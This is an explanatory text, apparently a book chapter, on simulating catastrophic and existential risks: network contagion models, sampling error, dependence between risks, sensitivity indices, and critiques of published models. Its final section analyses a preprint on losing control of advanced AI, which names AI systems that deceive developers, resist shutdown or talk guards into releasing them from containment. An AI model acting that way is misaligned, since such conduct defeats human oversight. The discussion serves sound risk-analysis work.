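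Szymanski and colleagues found that their model with contagion fit the data significantly better, at the 1% level, than a version in which risks start only by themselves. In long simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at once with contagion and 10.75 without it. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) report in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* that the model also beat a wider set of 60 alternatives.

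A better fit doesn't prove that one risk sets off another, because a common cause that made many risks active in the same months would also improve the fit. The 2008 financial crisis fell in the middle of the data and could easily have had this effect.

The experts' ratings also came after the events they helped to explain, since the ratings were for the decade after 2012 and the history ended in 2012. Szymanski and colleagues found that the ratings, read directly as ten-year probabilities, matched the history almost as well as the best version without contagion. They took this as evidence that the experts were excellent forecasters, but the experts may simply have remembered which risks had been active.

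The data determined the average strength of contagion, and the experts decided which risks were linked. The researchers assumed that every link runs both ways. This gives up one of the main advantages of a year-by-year model over a correlation matrix, the ability to show which risk affects the other. A link can still be stronger in one direction than the other, but only because each risk has its own rating.

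Recovery depends on an even stronger assumption. The experts never estimated how long a risk would last, so the model infers it from how likely they thought the risk was. The fitted value of γ gives these average durations:

| Expert rating | Average duration once active |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 3 | 1 year |
| 4 | 11.5 years |

This may suit chronic problems such as income disparity, which experts rate as likely and which tend to persist. It would be badly wrong for a nuclear war, which is unlikely in any decade but could take generations to recover from. Szymanski and colleagues also tested whether a risk's neighbours affect its recovery and found no effect. That may be true of the problems of 2000 to 2012, but a country would surely recover more slowly from a pandemic during a world war.

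Some of the model's results extend far beyond the thirteen years of data it was fitted to. Szymanski and colleagues simulated a cascade that began with one highly contagious risk and in which other risks could start only through contagion. It had more than a 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or about eight centuries. This result assumes that the fitted pattern holds for that long and that no government takes new action in response.

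"Severe income disparity" was the most contagious of the 50 risks in the network and was active 90% of the time. Niu and colleagues compared the World Economic Forum's yearly lists and found that it had dropped off by 2015. It disappeared because the Forum changed how it defined its risks, not because income disparity had gone away. A modeller who used the later list would have to leave out what had been the most important risk.

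### How much history is enough

Lin and colleagues tested how far to trust parameters fitted to a short record, using an imaginary city of 56 houses for which they could choose the true parameters and generate unlimited history. They generated fifty histories for each of several lengths, from 100 to 6,400 days, and tried to recover the parameters from each one. The typical error was inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length, so halving the error required a record four times as long.

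The two parameters that control how fires start were the hardest to recover. A record shows that a house caught fire, but not whether the fire began inside or spread from next door. A high rate of internal fires with weak contagion can therefore produce much the same record as a low rate with strong contagion. Imprecision in these two parameters matters most for a model of escalation, because it makes risks that spread hard to distinguish from risks that merely happen often.

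For the global risks, Lin and colleagues treated the parameters fitted to 2000–2012 as true, used them to generate artificial histories of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, and refitted the model 125 times for each length. The predicted number of new events became more consistent as the histories and the simulated futures grew longer.

The artificial histories came from the model, so the test measures only the error that would remain if the model were correct. It can't reveal a missing common cause or a link that the experts wrongly assumed. A better test would be to predict which risks became active after 2012 and compare the predictions with what happened.

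In the city, the estimates were also more precise when fires were more frequent, so the number of events in the record matters as well as its length. Thirteen years were enough to fit three parameters because several of the 50 risks were active at almost any time. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the method to existential risks, since no record of human history, however long, could include human extinction.

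### Nineteen indicators to 2075

In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad ask how many catastrophes it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction. They assume that particular catastrophes happen, rather than trying to estimate how likely they are, and project the consequences for 19 indicators, including GDP, trade, population, patents and carbon dioxide.

The simulation uses five scenarios whose main events are fixed in advance. In one, a drought destroys half of the world's food production in 2055. In another, a world war begins that year. The others feature runaway AI, leaks of synthetic organisms from laboratories, and a long economic boom that ends in collapse. No random draws decide whether or when these events happen, so this is not a Monte Carlo simulation and its output contains no probabilities.

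For each indicator, Undheim and Ahmad extended the historical trend and changed its growth rate according to the scenario. A medium shock changes the rate by 30% and a severe one by 50%, so a severe shock would slow an economy growing at 3.5% a year to 1.75%. They found that the world would recover within 25 years from any single catastrophe, but that several in quick succession around 2050 could prevent any visible recovery by 2075. With a modest interaction effect, three to five coinciding catastrophes would put humanity on a path to extinction.

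This contrast comes largely from the assumptions. After a single catastrophe, growth mostly slows instead of turning negative, and the recovery follows the pattern of the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. When catastrophes coincide, Undheim and Ahmad make growth negative and allow only a "minimal rebound" before 2075. In the scenario where every catastrophe happens, they also multiply the damage by 1.1 to 1.3. The lack of recovery is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding about the world.

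The recoveries from single catastrophes are no more convincing. In the AI and synthetic-biology scenarios, GDP keeps rising, so there is no economic collapse to recover from. In the world war scenario, GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 and has barely returned to the 2025 level by 2075. Taken literally, this recovery requires growth of about 38% a year for five years, more than ten times the average rate since 1961 in the paper's own data.

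*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* also gives different figures for the number of catastrophes needed, with three to five in its summary and "two or more" in its conclusion. It reports that when two coinciding events simply doubled the damage, severe effects began only at five to seven. Since the result is so sensitive to the interaction effect, the size of that effect would need strong evidence. The model's historical data cover the trends of separate indicators and the shape of past recoveries, but not how much worse one global catastrophe makes another.

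Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that they modelled only economic growth and decline, and that even their worst scenario doesn't reach extinction. They recommend adding mortality to future models. Without it, inferring human extinction from a shrinking economy is a guess, because for most of history people lived on a tiny fraction of today's output.

### The Apocalypse Clock

The *Apocalypse Clock* is a private web project that condenses 23 threats into a single year. Visitors can change its assumptions and rerun the model in their browser. The large year on the page is the model's 90th percentile estimate of when enough threats will have passed a critical level to set off a cascade. It is later than the model's central estimate and is not a prediction of doomsday.

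The model scores each threat on six criteria: scale, urgency, acceleration, interdependence, irreversibility and governance failure. Each parameter has a range, and according to the page, the parameters come mainly from official reports, scientific literature and institutional datasets. The program then raises the scores of threats that depend on others, projects the scores forward and finds when they cross a threshold, set close to 8.5 by default. Monte Carlo sampling repeats the calculation with different values from the ranges.

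In the war example, the program drew random numbers to decide whether a war happened, whereas the *Apocalypse Clock* draws random values for uncertain scores and growth rates, then calculates when the threats become critical. Its percentages are therefore probabilities of crossing a threshold that the modeller chose. According to its page, they are not empirical probabilities of collapse.

All of the interactions are assumed. A map on the page shows which threats influence which others, and one amplification factor sets the strength of that influence. The page describes this factor as "a scenario assumption" and warns that high values can saturate the scores. Many threats would then score at or near the maximum, making them hard to tell apart. Interdependence is also one of the six criteria, so a highly connected threat's connections may be counted twice, once in its original score and again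 through the amplification.

The *Apocalypse Clock* combines the threats in four ways and displays the results side by side. A compensatory rule lets low scores offset high ones, while a maximum rule counts only the worst threat. A third rule gives more weight to threats with more connections, and the cascade rule takes effect only when enough threats are active together. Visitors can see how much the year depends on the choice of rule. But all four rules use the same scores, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the scores were right. The page describes the model as a heuristic and "Not a validated forecast of collapse, extinction or catastrophe".

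## How many scenarios to run and which inputs decide the result

Running 10,000 scenarios is usually enough to estimate the total risk from A and B, whether the program draws a whole century at once with a copula or steps through it year by year. Rarer outcomes can require far more, and running more scenarios won't correct a bad input.

### Sampling error

The number of scenarios that contain an event varies from run to run. If the event has probability *p* and the program runs *N* scenarios, the average count is *Np* and its standard deviation is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative sampling error:

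relative error = √((1 − p) / (Np))

This is one standard error as a share of the true value. When the count is reasonably large, about two-thirds of runs give an estimate within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% give one within two.

| Probability of the event | Average count in 10,000 scenarios | Relative error | Scenarios needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (risk A) | 1,000 | 3% | 900 |
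| 3% (risk B) | 300 | 5.7% | 3,200 |
| 0.3% (A and B, if independent) | 30 | 18% | 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1,000% | 100 million |

For A, a 3% relative error is 0.3 percentage points, so most runs will estimate its probability at between 9.7% and 10.3%. The one-in-a-million event doesn't occur at all in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, the event's estimated probability is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

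For rare events, the relative error in the estimated probability is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of scenarios in which the event occurs, so a 10% error requires about a hundred such scenarios. Halving the error requires running four times as many scenarios in total.

Detecting a small difference between two versions of a model takes more scenarios than estimating the total risk in one. Total risk was 12.7% under independence and 12.3% in the fragile-world model, a difference of 0.4 points. With 10,000 scenarios per run, each figure has a standard error of about 0.33 points, and the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of 0.47 points, which is larger than the difference being measured. About one time in five, two such runs would give the wrong order for the models.

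The usual remedy is to reuse the same random numbers in both runs. Suppose a policy cuts A from 10% to 9%, which lowers total risk by 0.97 percentage points. With fresh random numbers, the standard error of the estimated reduction is 0.46 points. With the same numbers, the two runs differ only in the roughly 97 scenarios where A's draw was between 0.09 and 0.10 and B didn't happen, and the standard error falls to 0.1 points. Getting the same precision with fresh numbers would take more than twenty times as many scenarios.

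### Events that never appear

If an event never occurs in a simulation, the number of scenarios still gives an upper bound on its probability. For an event with probability *p*, the chance that it occurs in none of *N* scenarios is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 scenarios without the event, a modeller can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 1 in 3,300. Ord's figure for natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000, is well under that limit, and at that probability 37% of 10,000-scenario runs would contain no such event. The bound applies to the probability implied by the model, which may be very different from the real-world probability.

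Running 100 million scenarios is easy if each takes two random draws. A program that steps through a hundred years with ten risks needs up to 1,000 draws per scenario, or 100 billion in all. Importance sampling can avoid most of that work. It makes the rare event more common in the simulation, then gives each occurrence a smaller weight to compensate.

Take two independent risks of 1 in 1,000 each, Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change. Both happen in one scenario in a million. The program works as follows:

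1. Simulate each risk with a probability of 10% instead of 0.1%. Both now happen in 1% of scenarios, or about 100 out of 10,000.
2. Give each of those scenarios a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated one. This is (0.001 / 0.1)², or 0.0001.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of scenarios. The result is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

With about 100 hits, the relative error is 10%. Ordinary sampling would have needed 10,000 times as many scenarios for the same accuracy. Here, multiplying the probabilities gives the same answer without simulation, but the method also works where no formula exists. With a Gaussian copula, for instance, the program can move the centres of the bell curves towards the thresholds and reweight the results.

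The modeller has to know in advance how the rare event comes about. Suppose a third hazard, with a probability of 1 in 500,000, would set off both catastrophes, and the modeller didn't think to sample it more often. The true joint probability is about three in a million. About 98% of runs would never draw the third hazard and would give an estimate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In most of the remaining runs it would appear once, with a weight slightly above 1, and the estimate would be about forty times too high.

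### Two loops for two kinds of doubt

A modeller can use a two-level simulation to separate sampling error from doubt about the inputs, such as whether A's probability is really 10%. The outer loop draws a value for every uncertain parameter, and the inner loop runs many scenarios with those values fixed. Each pass of the outer loop gives one estimate of total risk, so 1,000 passes with 10,000 scenarios each would give 1,000 estimates from ten million scenarios.

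In the earlier example, A was equally likely to have a probability of 5% or 15%, so total risk was either 7.85% or 17.55%. These two values have a standard deviation of 4.85 percentage points. With only 100 scenarios in the inner loop, sampling error adds noise to every estimate and raises the standard deviation across the outer loop to about 5.9 points. With 10,000 inner scenarios it is 4.86, and with a million it is 4.85. Running more scenarios would not reduce it further, because the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about A.

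A program with one loop can draw a new value for A in every scenario. It gets the right average risk, 12.7%, more efficiently than the two-level version. But after 10,000 scenarios the standard error is 0.33 points, which makes 12.7% look like a precise estimate of the risk. The two-level simulation shows that the modeller believes the risk is either 7.85% or 17.55%. If the events are independent once the parameters are fixed, the formula for total risk can replace the inner loop and remove its sampling error.

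The outer loop needs its own assumption about how the modeller's uncertainties about different parameters depend on each other. In an online exchange about combining estimates for several existential risks, a reader raised the problem of uncertainty shared across risks, such as whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. Jonas, who had written the original post, conceded that the uncertainties might not always be independent, but thought they often would be, since uncertainty about AI probably has little to do with uncertainty about pandemics.

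Suppose B's probability is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 1% or 5%. If the uncertainties about A and B are unrelated, total risk has four equally likely values, ranging from 5.95% to 19.25%. If A and B are instead always both high or both low, total risk is either 5.95% or 19.25%. The average hardly changes, from 12.7% to 12.6%, but the chance of each extreme doubles from 25% to 50%. For two risks as different as AI and pandemics, Jonas may be right about most of the uncertainty, but a modeller can still draw one shared value for the part that concerns recovery.

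Neither loop corrects a mistake in the model, because an error such as a misplaced minus sign would affect all ten million scenarios in the same way. Ord and colleagues distinguish parameter uncertainty from the chance that the theory behind a calculation is wrong, that the model represents the theory badly, or that someone made an arithmetic error.

### What moves total risk

Ord's figures give a total risk of 17.8% if the risks are independent. If the marginal probabilities stay fixed, the total must lie between 10.0% and 19.0%, however the risks depend on each other.

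The largest risk sets the lower bound on the total. AI causes a catastrophe in 1,000 of 10,000 scenarios, so the total risk is at least 10%. It equals 10% when every other catastrophe happens in a scenario that also contains an AI catastrophe.

The upper bound is the sum of the marginal probabilities, because each catastrophe can add at most one scenario to the count. Ord's entries sum to 19.0%, and the total reaches that figure if no two catastrophes ever share a scenario. In general:

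largest marginal ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the marginals (or 100%, if the sum is higher)

As with A and B, positive correlation lowers the total by putting more catastrophes in the same scenarios. With three or more risks, the total also depends on how often three catastrophes occur together, which pairwise correlations don't fully determine. But these triple overlaps are tiny for probabilities as small as most of Ord's.

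The extremes are unlikely, so a strong but believable common cause is a more useful test. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fragile century, in which each of Ord's risks is three times its listed value, and that each is half its listed value otherwise. Every risk is then six times as likely in a fragile century as in a stable one, but the marginals are unchanged. Total risk is 47.2% in a fragile century and 9.2% in a stable one, for an average of 16.8%. This is one percentage point lower than if the risks were independent, and changing the AI estimate from 10% to 8.9% would have the same effect.

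The AI estimate could easily be wrong by far more than that. With the other figures fixed and the risks independent, an AI probability of 1% gives a total risk of 9.6%, and 30% gives 36.1%. If total risk is the output that matters, refining the AI estimate is therefore a better use of a modeller's time than refining the correlation matrix.

These bounds hold only if each risk's marginal probability already includes the effects of the other risks. If a modeller adds escalation to peacetime probabilities, the total can exceed 19.0%.

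### What dependence changes

With marginals of 10% and 3%, the joint probability of A and B can be anything from zero to 3%. The value of removing a risk also changes with the overlap. Removing A helps only in scenarios where A happens and B doesn't, since the others still contain a catastrophe:

gain from removing A = P(A) − P(A and B)

| Relation between A and B | Joint probability | Total risk | Gain from removing A | Gain from removing B |
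|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 13% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Independent | 0.3% | 12.7% | 9.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Fragile world | 0.7% | 12.3% | 9.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Gaussian copula, latent correlation 0.6 | 1.6% | 11.4% | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |
| B only when A happens | 3% | 10% | 7 points | 0 points |

The value of removing the smaller risk, B, is much more sensitive to dependence. Moving from independence to the fragile world reduces the value of removing A by 4% and of removing B by 15%. In the last row, removing B achieves nothing, because A also occurs in every century when B does. Ord makes the general point in *The Precipice* that larger risks matter disproportionately more, and increasingly so as risks become more correlated. Here, A's probability is 3.3 times B's, but removing A is worth 3.6 times as much as removing B under independence and 4 times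 as much in the fragile world.

The gain of 7 points in the last row assumes that B would still happen if someone prevented A, as it would if both came from a common cause. If A causes B, preventing A also prevents B, and the gain is the full 10 points.

Ord expects most pairs of risks to have some positive correlation. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, an unsigned set of notes on his comparison of risks, asks whether that is justified and whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. It also describes a check, attributed to the book, of assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and seeing how the conclusions change. In the table, A stays ahead of B in every row, so the decision to work on A first is safe if the two cost the same to remove, but the decision to spend anything on B is not safe.

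People have proposed some anti-correlated risks. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats hostile artificial general intelligence as anti-correlated with the "great filter", which is whatever stops life elsewhere from developing into civilisations that we could see. He builds models in which humanity is at risk from at most one of the two. One reason to think so is that an AI that destroyed its makers might then spread through space itself, and so wouldn't explain why space looks empty. If at most one of the dangers is real, the top row of the table applies.

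The same arithmetic works for a common cause. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes Ord's guess that about a tenth of the existential risk this century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of his one-in-six total is 1.7 percentage points. Removing the "nuclear war" entry from his table lowers the total by only 0.08 points if the risks are independent. If his guess is right, ruling out great-power war would therefore reduce the total about twenty times as much as removing that entry, though he says precision is impossible here.

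### Dividing a budget

Few projects remove a risk entirely, so funders usually have to divide money between partial reductions. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) derives the best way to do this when the risks are independent. For each risk, the probability of surviving it is divided by the amount that each dollar adds to that probability. The next dollar should always go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on that risk raises its ratio until it equals the next lowest, after which the two risks share the money.

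Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving risk A and a 97% chance of surviving risk B, and $100 million would cut either risk by one percentage point. The first $700 million should then all go to A, but dividing the money wrongly would make little difference. Spending the first $100 million on A would lower total risk by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.94 if it were split evenly.

In the online discussion of the study, a commenter noted that one of its examples had catastrophe probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. Elga replied by comparing equal small improvements against two risks. If the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, working on the worse risk does 10% more good, and if they are 80% and 99%, it does 24% more. He added that Ord had already noted, in his appendix on combining risks, that the effect is slight when every risk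 is close to zero. For A and B, the advantage is 8%, which a modest difference in cost would outweigh.

Correlation increases A's advantage from 8% to 21%. In the fragile world, a policy that lowers A by one point overall, by the same proportion in fragile and stable centuries, reduces total risk by 0.93 points. The same policy for B reduces it by 0.77 points. A difference in cost between the two policies could still reverse A's advantage.

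According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends allocating money to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. His rule differs from that of Elga and colleagues because they assume that every dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the last, which they concede is unrealistic. If the first projects on each risk are the most effective, spreading the money makes sense.

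A risk's contribution is hard to define because the gains from removing each risk separately may not add up to the total. Under independence, removing A gains 9.7 points and removing B gains 2.7, which adds up to 12.4 rather than the total of 12.7. When B happens only alongside A, the separate gains add up to 7 out of 10, and the other 3 points are gained only if both risks are removed. One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each risk's gain over every order of removal. Removing A gains 7 points if it goes first and 10 if B has already gone, so A's contribution is 8.5 points. By the same reasoning B's is 1.5, and the two sum to 10. A modeller who wants to divide a budget proportionally should probably use this method, though ten risks have 3.6 million possible orders, so the program would have to sample them.

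Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and argues that a high estimate of total existential risk tends to weaken the case for spending money to reduce it. Part of the reason is visible in a single century. With Ord's figures, eliminating engineered pandemics lowers total risk by 2.8 points. If the AI risk is 30% instead of 10%, it lowers total risk by only 2.2 points, because more of the simulated centuries saved from a pandemic are lost to AI. Eliminating AI risk itself would be worth more in that case.

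Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of listing projects one by one. In their experiments, which had 2,072 participants in all, people in one condition spread the money too evenly even when shown the factor by which the budget could multiply each survival probability. A simulation can calculate a complete budget's effect on total risk even when the risks depend on one another and no simple ratio works.

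### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity test holds every input at its best estimate, moves one across its plausible range and records how far the output moves. The modeller then resets that input and goes on to the next. A comment on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that the factor of three by which Ord thought each estimate could be off is roughly what rounding to the nearest power of ten would produce. With the risks independent, that range gives:

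| Estimate varied | Range | Total risk | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 3.3% to 30% | 11.8% to 36.1% | 24.3 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1.1% to 10% | 16.0% to 23.5% | 7.6 points |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1.1% to 10% | 16.0% to 23.5% | 7.6 points |
| Other human-made risks | 0.7% to 6% | 16.7% to 21.2% | 4.5 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.03% to 0.3% | 17.8% to 18.0% | 0.2 points |

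The same multiplier produces a bigger swing for a bigger estimate, so this test nearly always ranks the largest risk first. The ranking describes the model accurately, but it may partly reflect chance errors in the estimates. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* models how the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be an overestimate, could distort rankings of existential risks, using Ord's as the example. For example, ten risks might each have a true probability of 1%, and an expert's estimates might each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are lognormal and independent, the highest estimate will typically be about 8%. A sensitivity test would then show one risk dominating, although all ten are equally likely.

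Changing one input at a time also misses interactions. Suppose two safety layers fail independently, each with probability 20%, so that both fail with probability 4%. Raising either layer's failure probability to 80% raises the joint probability to 16%, an increase of 12 points. Raising both to 80% gives a joint probability of 64%, whereas adding the two separate increases to the original 4% gives only 28%. The starting point matters as well. If both layers start at 80%, lowering one to 20% reduces the joint probability by 48 points, four times the change from raising one layer when both start at 20%.

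An interaction can even hide an input's effect completely. If the best estimate is that war doesn't affect pandemics, the multiplier is 1, and changing the frequency of war alone doesn't change the pandemic's probability. Changing the multiplier alone would show a small effect. Only a test that changes both together would include a century in which wars are frequent and each one makes a terminal pandemic ten times as likely.

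### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure sensitivity while all the inputs vary together. The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that the input explains by itself:

first-order index = variance of the average output, given the input / total variance of the output

Take three uncertain inputs. A's probability is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and B's to be 1% or 5%. The dependence is equally likely to be none or the strongest possible, in which the rarer catastrophe happens only alongside the other. This makes eight combinations. Averaged over the other two inputs, total risk is 6.4% when A's probability is 5% and 16.3% when it is 15%. The variance of those two averages is 24.3 squared points, and the variance of all eight totals is 27.7, so A's index is 87.5%. Here are the indices for two outputs of the same model:

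| Source of variance | Total risk | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| B's probability | 2.9% | 31.4% |
| Dependence | 6.6% | 47.2% |
| Interactions | 3.0% | 21.3% |

Which inputs decide the result depends on which result the modeller wants. The dependence setting explains less than a fifteenth of the variance in total risk, even though it varies from one extreme to the other. It is the most important input for the joint probability, where A's probability hardly matters.

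A second measure, the total-effect index, adds the effect of every interaction that involves the input to its first-order index. An input can safely be fixed at one value only if its total-effect index is near zero. A low first-order index isn't enough, since the input may still affect the result through interactions with other inputs.

The indices show which estimate would be most worth improving. Learning A's true probability would reduce the variance in total risk by 87.5% on average. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks how much to spend on better estimates compared with reducing the risks directly. Sobol indices aren't enough to decide this because they don't account for what the research would cost or whether it could succeed.

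The calculation takes a lot of computing time. A common procedure needs *n* × (*k* + 2) passes of the outer loop for *k* inputs, where *n* is often 1,000 or more. With *n* = 1,000, ten probabilities and 45 correlations require 57,000 passes, or 570 million scenarios if each pass runs 10,000. Drawing the 45 correlations separately would also produce an invalid correlation matrix almost every time, so varying the strength of a few common causes is more practical.

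Sobol indices are meant for independent inputs. If the modeller's doubts about A and B are correlated, the shares of variance no longer add up neatly, because the variance they have in common could be assigned to either. An input that never varies has an index of zero, however important it is. For example, if a program treats the two risks as independent, the dependence between them will appear to explain none of the variance in the joint probability, instead of almost half.

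## Checking published simulations

Readers can often find the main problems in a published simulation with a calculator and the paper's own tables. The four models examined here are public and detailed enough to check this way. One covers several natural and human-made hazards, and the other three estimate the risk from AI.

### Five threats, five separate answers

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding the Great Filter*, studied five threats to civilisation. These are the main results:

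| Threat | Years | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 60 | Average time until war destroys civilisation |
| Climate change | 193 | Average time until a climate disaster destroys civilisation |
| Asteroids | 1,754 | Average time until a large impact |
| AI | 40 | Time until supercomputers outperform the human brain |
| Pandemics | 16 | Average time until a new influenza epidemic |

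Only the first three figures measure survival. Influenza epidemics are common, and civilisation has survived all of them. For AI, Jiang and colleagues extended the trend in supercomputer speed and didn't simulate a catastrophe. The other four results each come from 100,000 simulated histories.

The nuclear simulation starts with the world's 12,705 warheads in 2022. Each year the program changes that number by a random percentage that averages zero, converts the arsenal's total explosive power into a probability of extinction, and draws a random number to decide whether civilisation ends. Jiang and colleagues didn't know the average power of a warhead or how large a war would cause a severe nuclear winter, so they tried eight values for the first and six for the second. These are 12 of the 48 average survival times, in years:

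| Average warhead (tons of TNT) | Winter at 10,000 megatons | 3,000 megatons | 1,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 18,636 | 14,207 | 7,717 | 5,001 |
| 600,000 | 16,121 | 4,825 | 972 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,846 | 262 | 73 | 58 |

The longest survival time is more than 300 times the shortest. The abstract reports only the shortest, rounded to 60 years. It also ranks nuclear war among the most prominent present threats, ahead of asteroids, but in 28 of the 48 combinations, civilisation survives nuclear war for longer than the 1,754 years given for asteroids. Jiang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the whole grid, which readers need to check the ranking.

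The researchers chose not to estimate the uncertainty in their results, partly because they lacked information about errors in the data, and they warn that the true figures could be higher or lower. With 100,000 histories, the sampling error in the 58-year figure is only about 0.2 years. The grid prints the figure as 58.44, but this apparent precision reflects only the number of runs.

The program stops any history that reaches 20,000 years, on the assumption that the danger of nuclear war has then passed for good, and records its length as 20,000. This barely affects the 58-year result, but it lowers the long averages. If the yearly risk were constant, an average of 18,636 years would mean that about 87% of histories reached the cap, and the average without the cap would be about 140,000 years. Jiang and colleagues accept that the cap makes the long averages too low, but consider this harmless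 because they want a minimum estimate. Reporting the probability of surviving to a fixed date, such as 2100, would have avoided the problem.

The climate simulation assumes no risk of a civilisation-ending disaster up to 2°C of warming, then a yearly risk that rises linearly to 99% at 12°C. At 3°C, the yearly risk would be 9.9%. Jiang and colleagues expect warming to reach 2°C in 2054. If temperatures rose by only 0.02°C a year after that, civilisation would last an average of about 60 years from 2022, not 193, and faster warming would end it sooner. The program therefore seems to differ from its description. Jiang and colleagues published their code, so anyone can investigate why.

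### A yearly risk that wasn't yearly

For asteroids, Jiang and colleagues narrowed NASA's list of possible impactors to two objects, Bennu and 1950 DA. They applied the higher of the two impact probabilities in every simulated year.

NASA puts Bennu's total chance of hitting Earth through the year 2300 at about 1 in 1,750, or 0.057%. One divided by 0.00057 is 1,754, which is exactly the average survival time in the results. Jiang and colleagues appear to have used the probability for nearly three centuries as the annual probability. Spread evenly over the whole period, the probability would be about 1 in 490,000 a year.

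A constant rate doesn't suit Bennu's impact risk. *Bennu 2135/2182 orbits* (NASA's Scientific Visualization Studio, 2021) gives a 1 in 2,700 chance of an impact on 24 September 2182, so about two-thirds of the total risk falls on that day. A rate based on two known asteroids also leaves out every object astronomers haven't found yet.

Jiang and colleagues write that humanity's actual survival time depends on all the threats together, but their paper ends with the five separate figures. Combining the three that measure survival would have been easy. The program could draw all three hazards in each simulated year and stop at the first disaster. For constant, independent hazards, the yearly rates approximately add:

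1/60 + 1/193 + 1/1,754 ≈ 1/45

Average survival would be about 45 years. Replacing the nuclear figure of 60 with 18,636, from the other end of the grid, gives about 172 years. Both results are rough, since the climate risk isn't constant and the asteroid figure is probably wrong. They also assume that the risks don't interact. A model with interactions would have to let a warmer climate change the chance of war, for example.

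### Why the interval is so narrow

A preprint posted in June 2026 puts the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It compares this with several expert estimates, one of which ranges from 10% to 80%. The preprint's interval is only about three percentage points wide, which is surprising when experts disagree so much.

The model has six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers or one that resists being shut down. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three safeguards. Humanity loses control if a threat arises and all of its safeguards fail. For recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rapidly makes itself more capable, the most likely values give:

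0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016, or 1.6%

The 0.15 is the starting probability, and the other numbers are the chances that containment, limits on computing power and alignment techniques fail. The program adds the results for all six threats. It repeats the calculation 1,000 times, each time drawing every input independently from a range, such as 50% to 70% for the failure of containment.

Independent errors partly cancel out, because when one threat's probability is too high in a given draw, another's is often too low. If the six probabilities were equally large and equally uncertain, independent errors would make the standard deviation of their sum √6 times that of a single one. If the errors were fully shared, with the modeller misjudging all six in the same direction, it would be six times as large. The interval would then be 6/√6 ≈ 2.4 times as wide, or roughly 9% to 17%.

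Some of the error must be shared, because the model's 17 safeguard entries cover only 11 different safeguards. Alignment techniques and limits on computing power each appear under three threats. In a single draw, alignment techniques might fail 36% of the time against self-improvement and 54% of the time against deception, although the preprint gives the same range for both and bases it on the same evidence. Analysts of nuclear power plants call this kind of link between errors a state-of-knowledge correlation. For example, if they misjudge how often one valve fails, they make the same error for every identical valve.

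Drawing each safeguard only once would widen the interval by about a fifth. The bigger problem is that one mistaken belief could affect nearly every input. A modeller who underestimates how hard advanced AI is to control will probably set most of the starting probabilities and failure rates too low. If all 23 inputs were too high or too low together, the published ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 24%.

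The preprint's own sensitivity test supports the same conclusion. Moving all six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges lowers the total to 8.2%, and moving them to the top raises it to 17.9%. These extremes should fall outside a 90% interval, but they span a range three times as wide as the published interval, even though the test doesn't vary the safeguards. The preprint nevertheless presents the narrow interval as a sign of robust results.

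### Safeguards that fail together

The 12.8% estimate assumes that safeguards fail independently, so widening the interval wouldn't correct it. Under that assumption, all three safeguards against self-improvement fail 10.8% of the time. If they failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, they would all fail 40% of the time. Assuming the same for every threat raises the total from about 12% to 38%, without changing any of the most likely values. The true total is probably between these extremes, and most of that range lies above the published interval.

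The preprint lists independence among its assumptions and warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but the warning doesn't help someone who uses only the headline figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a nuclear plant's risk model to be detailed enough to "correctly model the major dependencies". By that standard, the preprint's model needs to include a common cause of failure for the safeguards, such as a race between developers.

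The model also assumes that no two threats cause a loss of control in the same future, so it can add their probabilities. This simplification is much safer, because treating the six threats as independent would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

The preprint's greatest strength is an appendix that lists every input with its range and source. According to the appendix, many of the numbers do not come directly from any source. For example, the containment failure rate is partly inferred from informal role-playing games in which someone playing an AI tried to persuade a human guard to release it.

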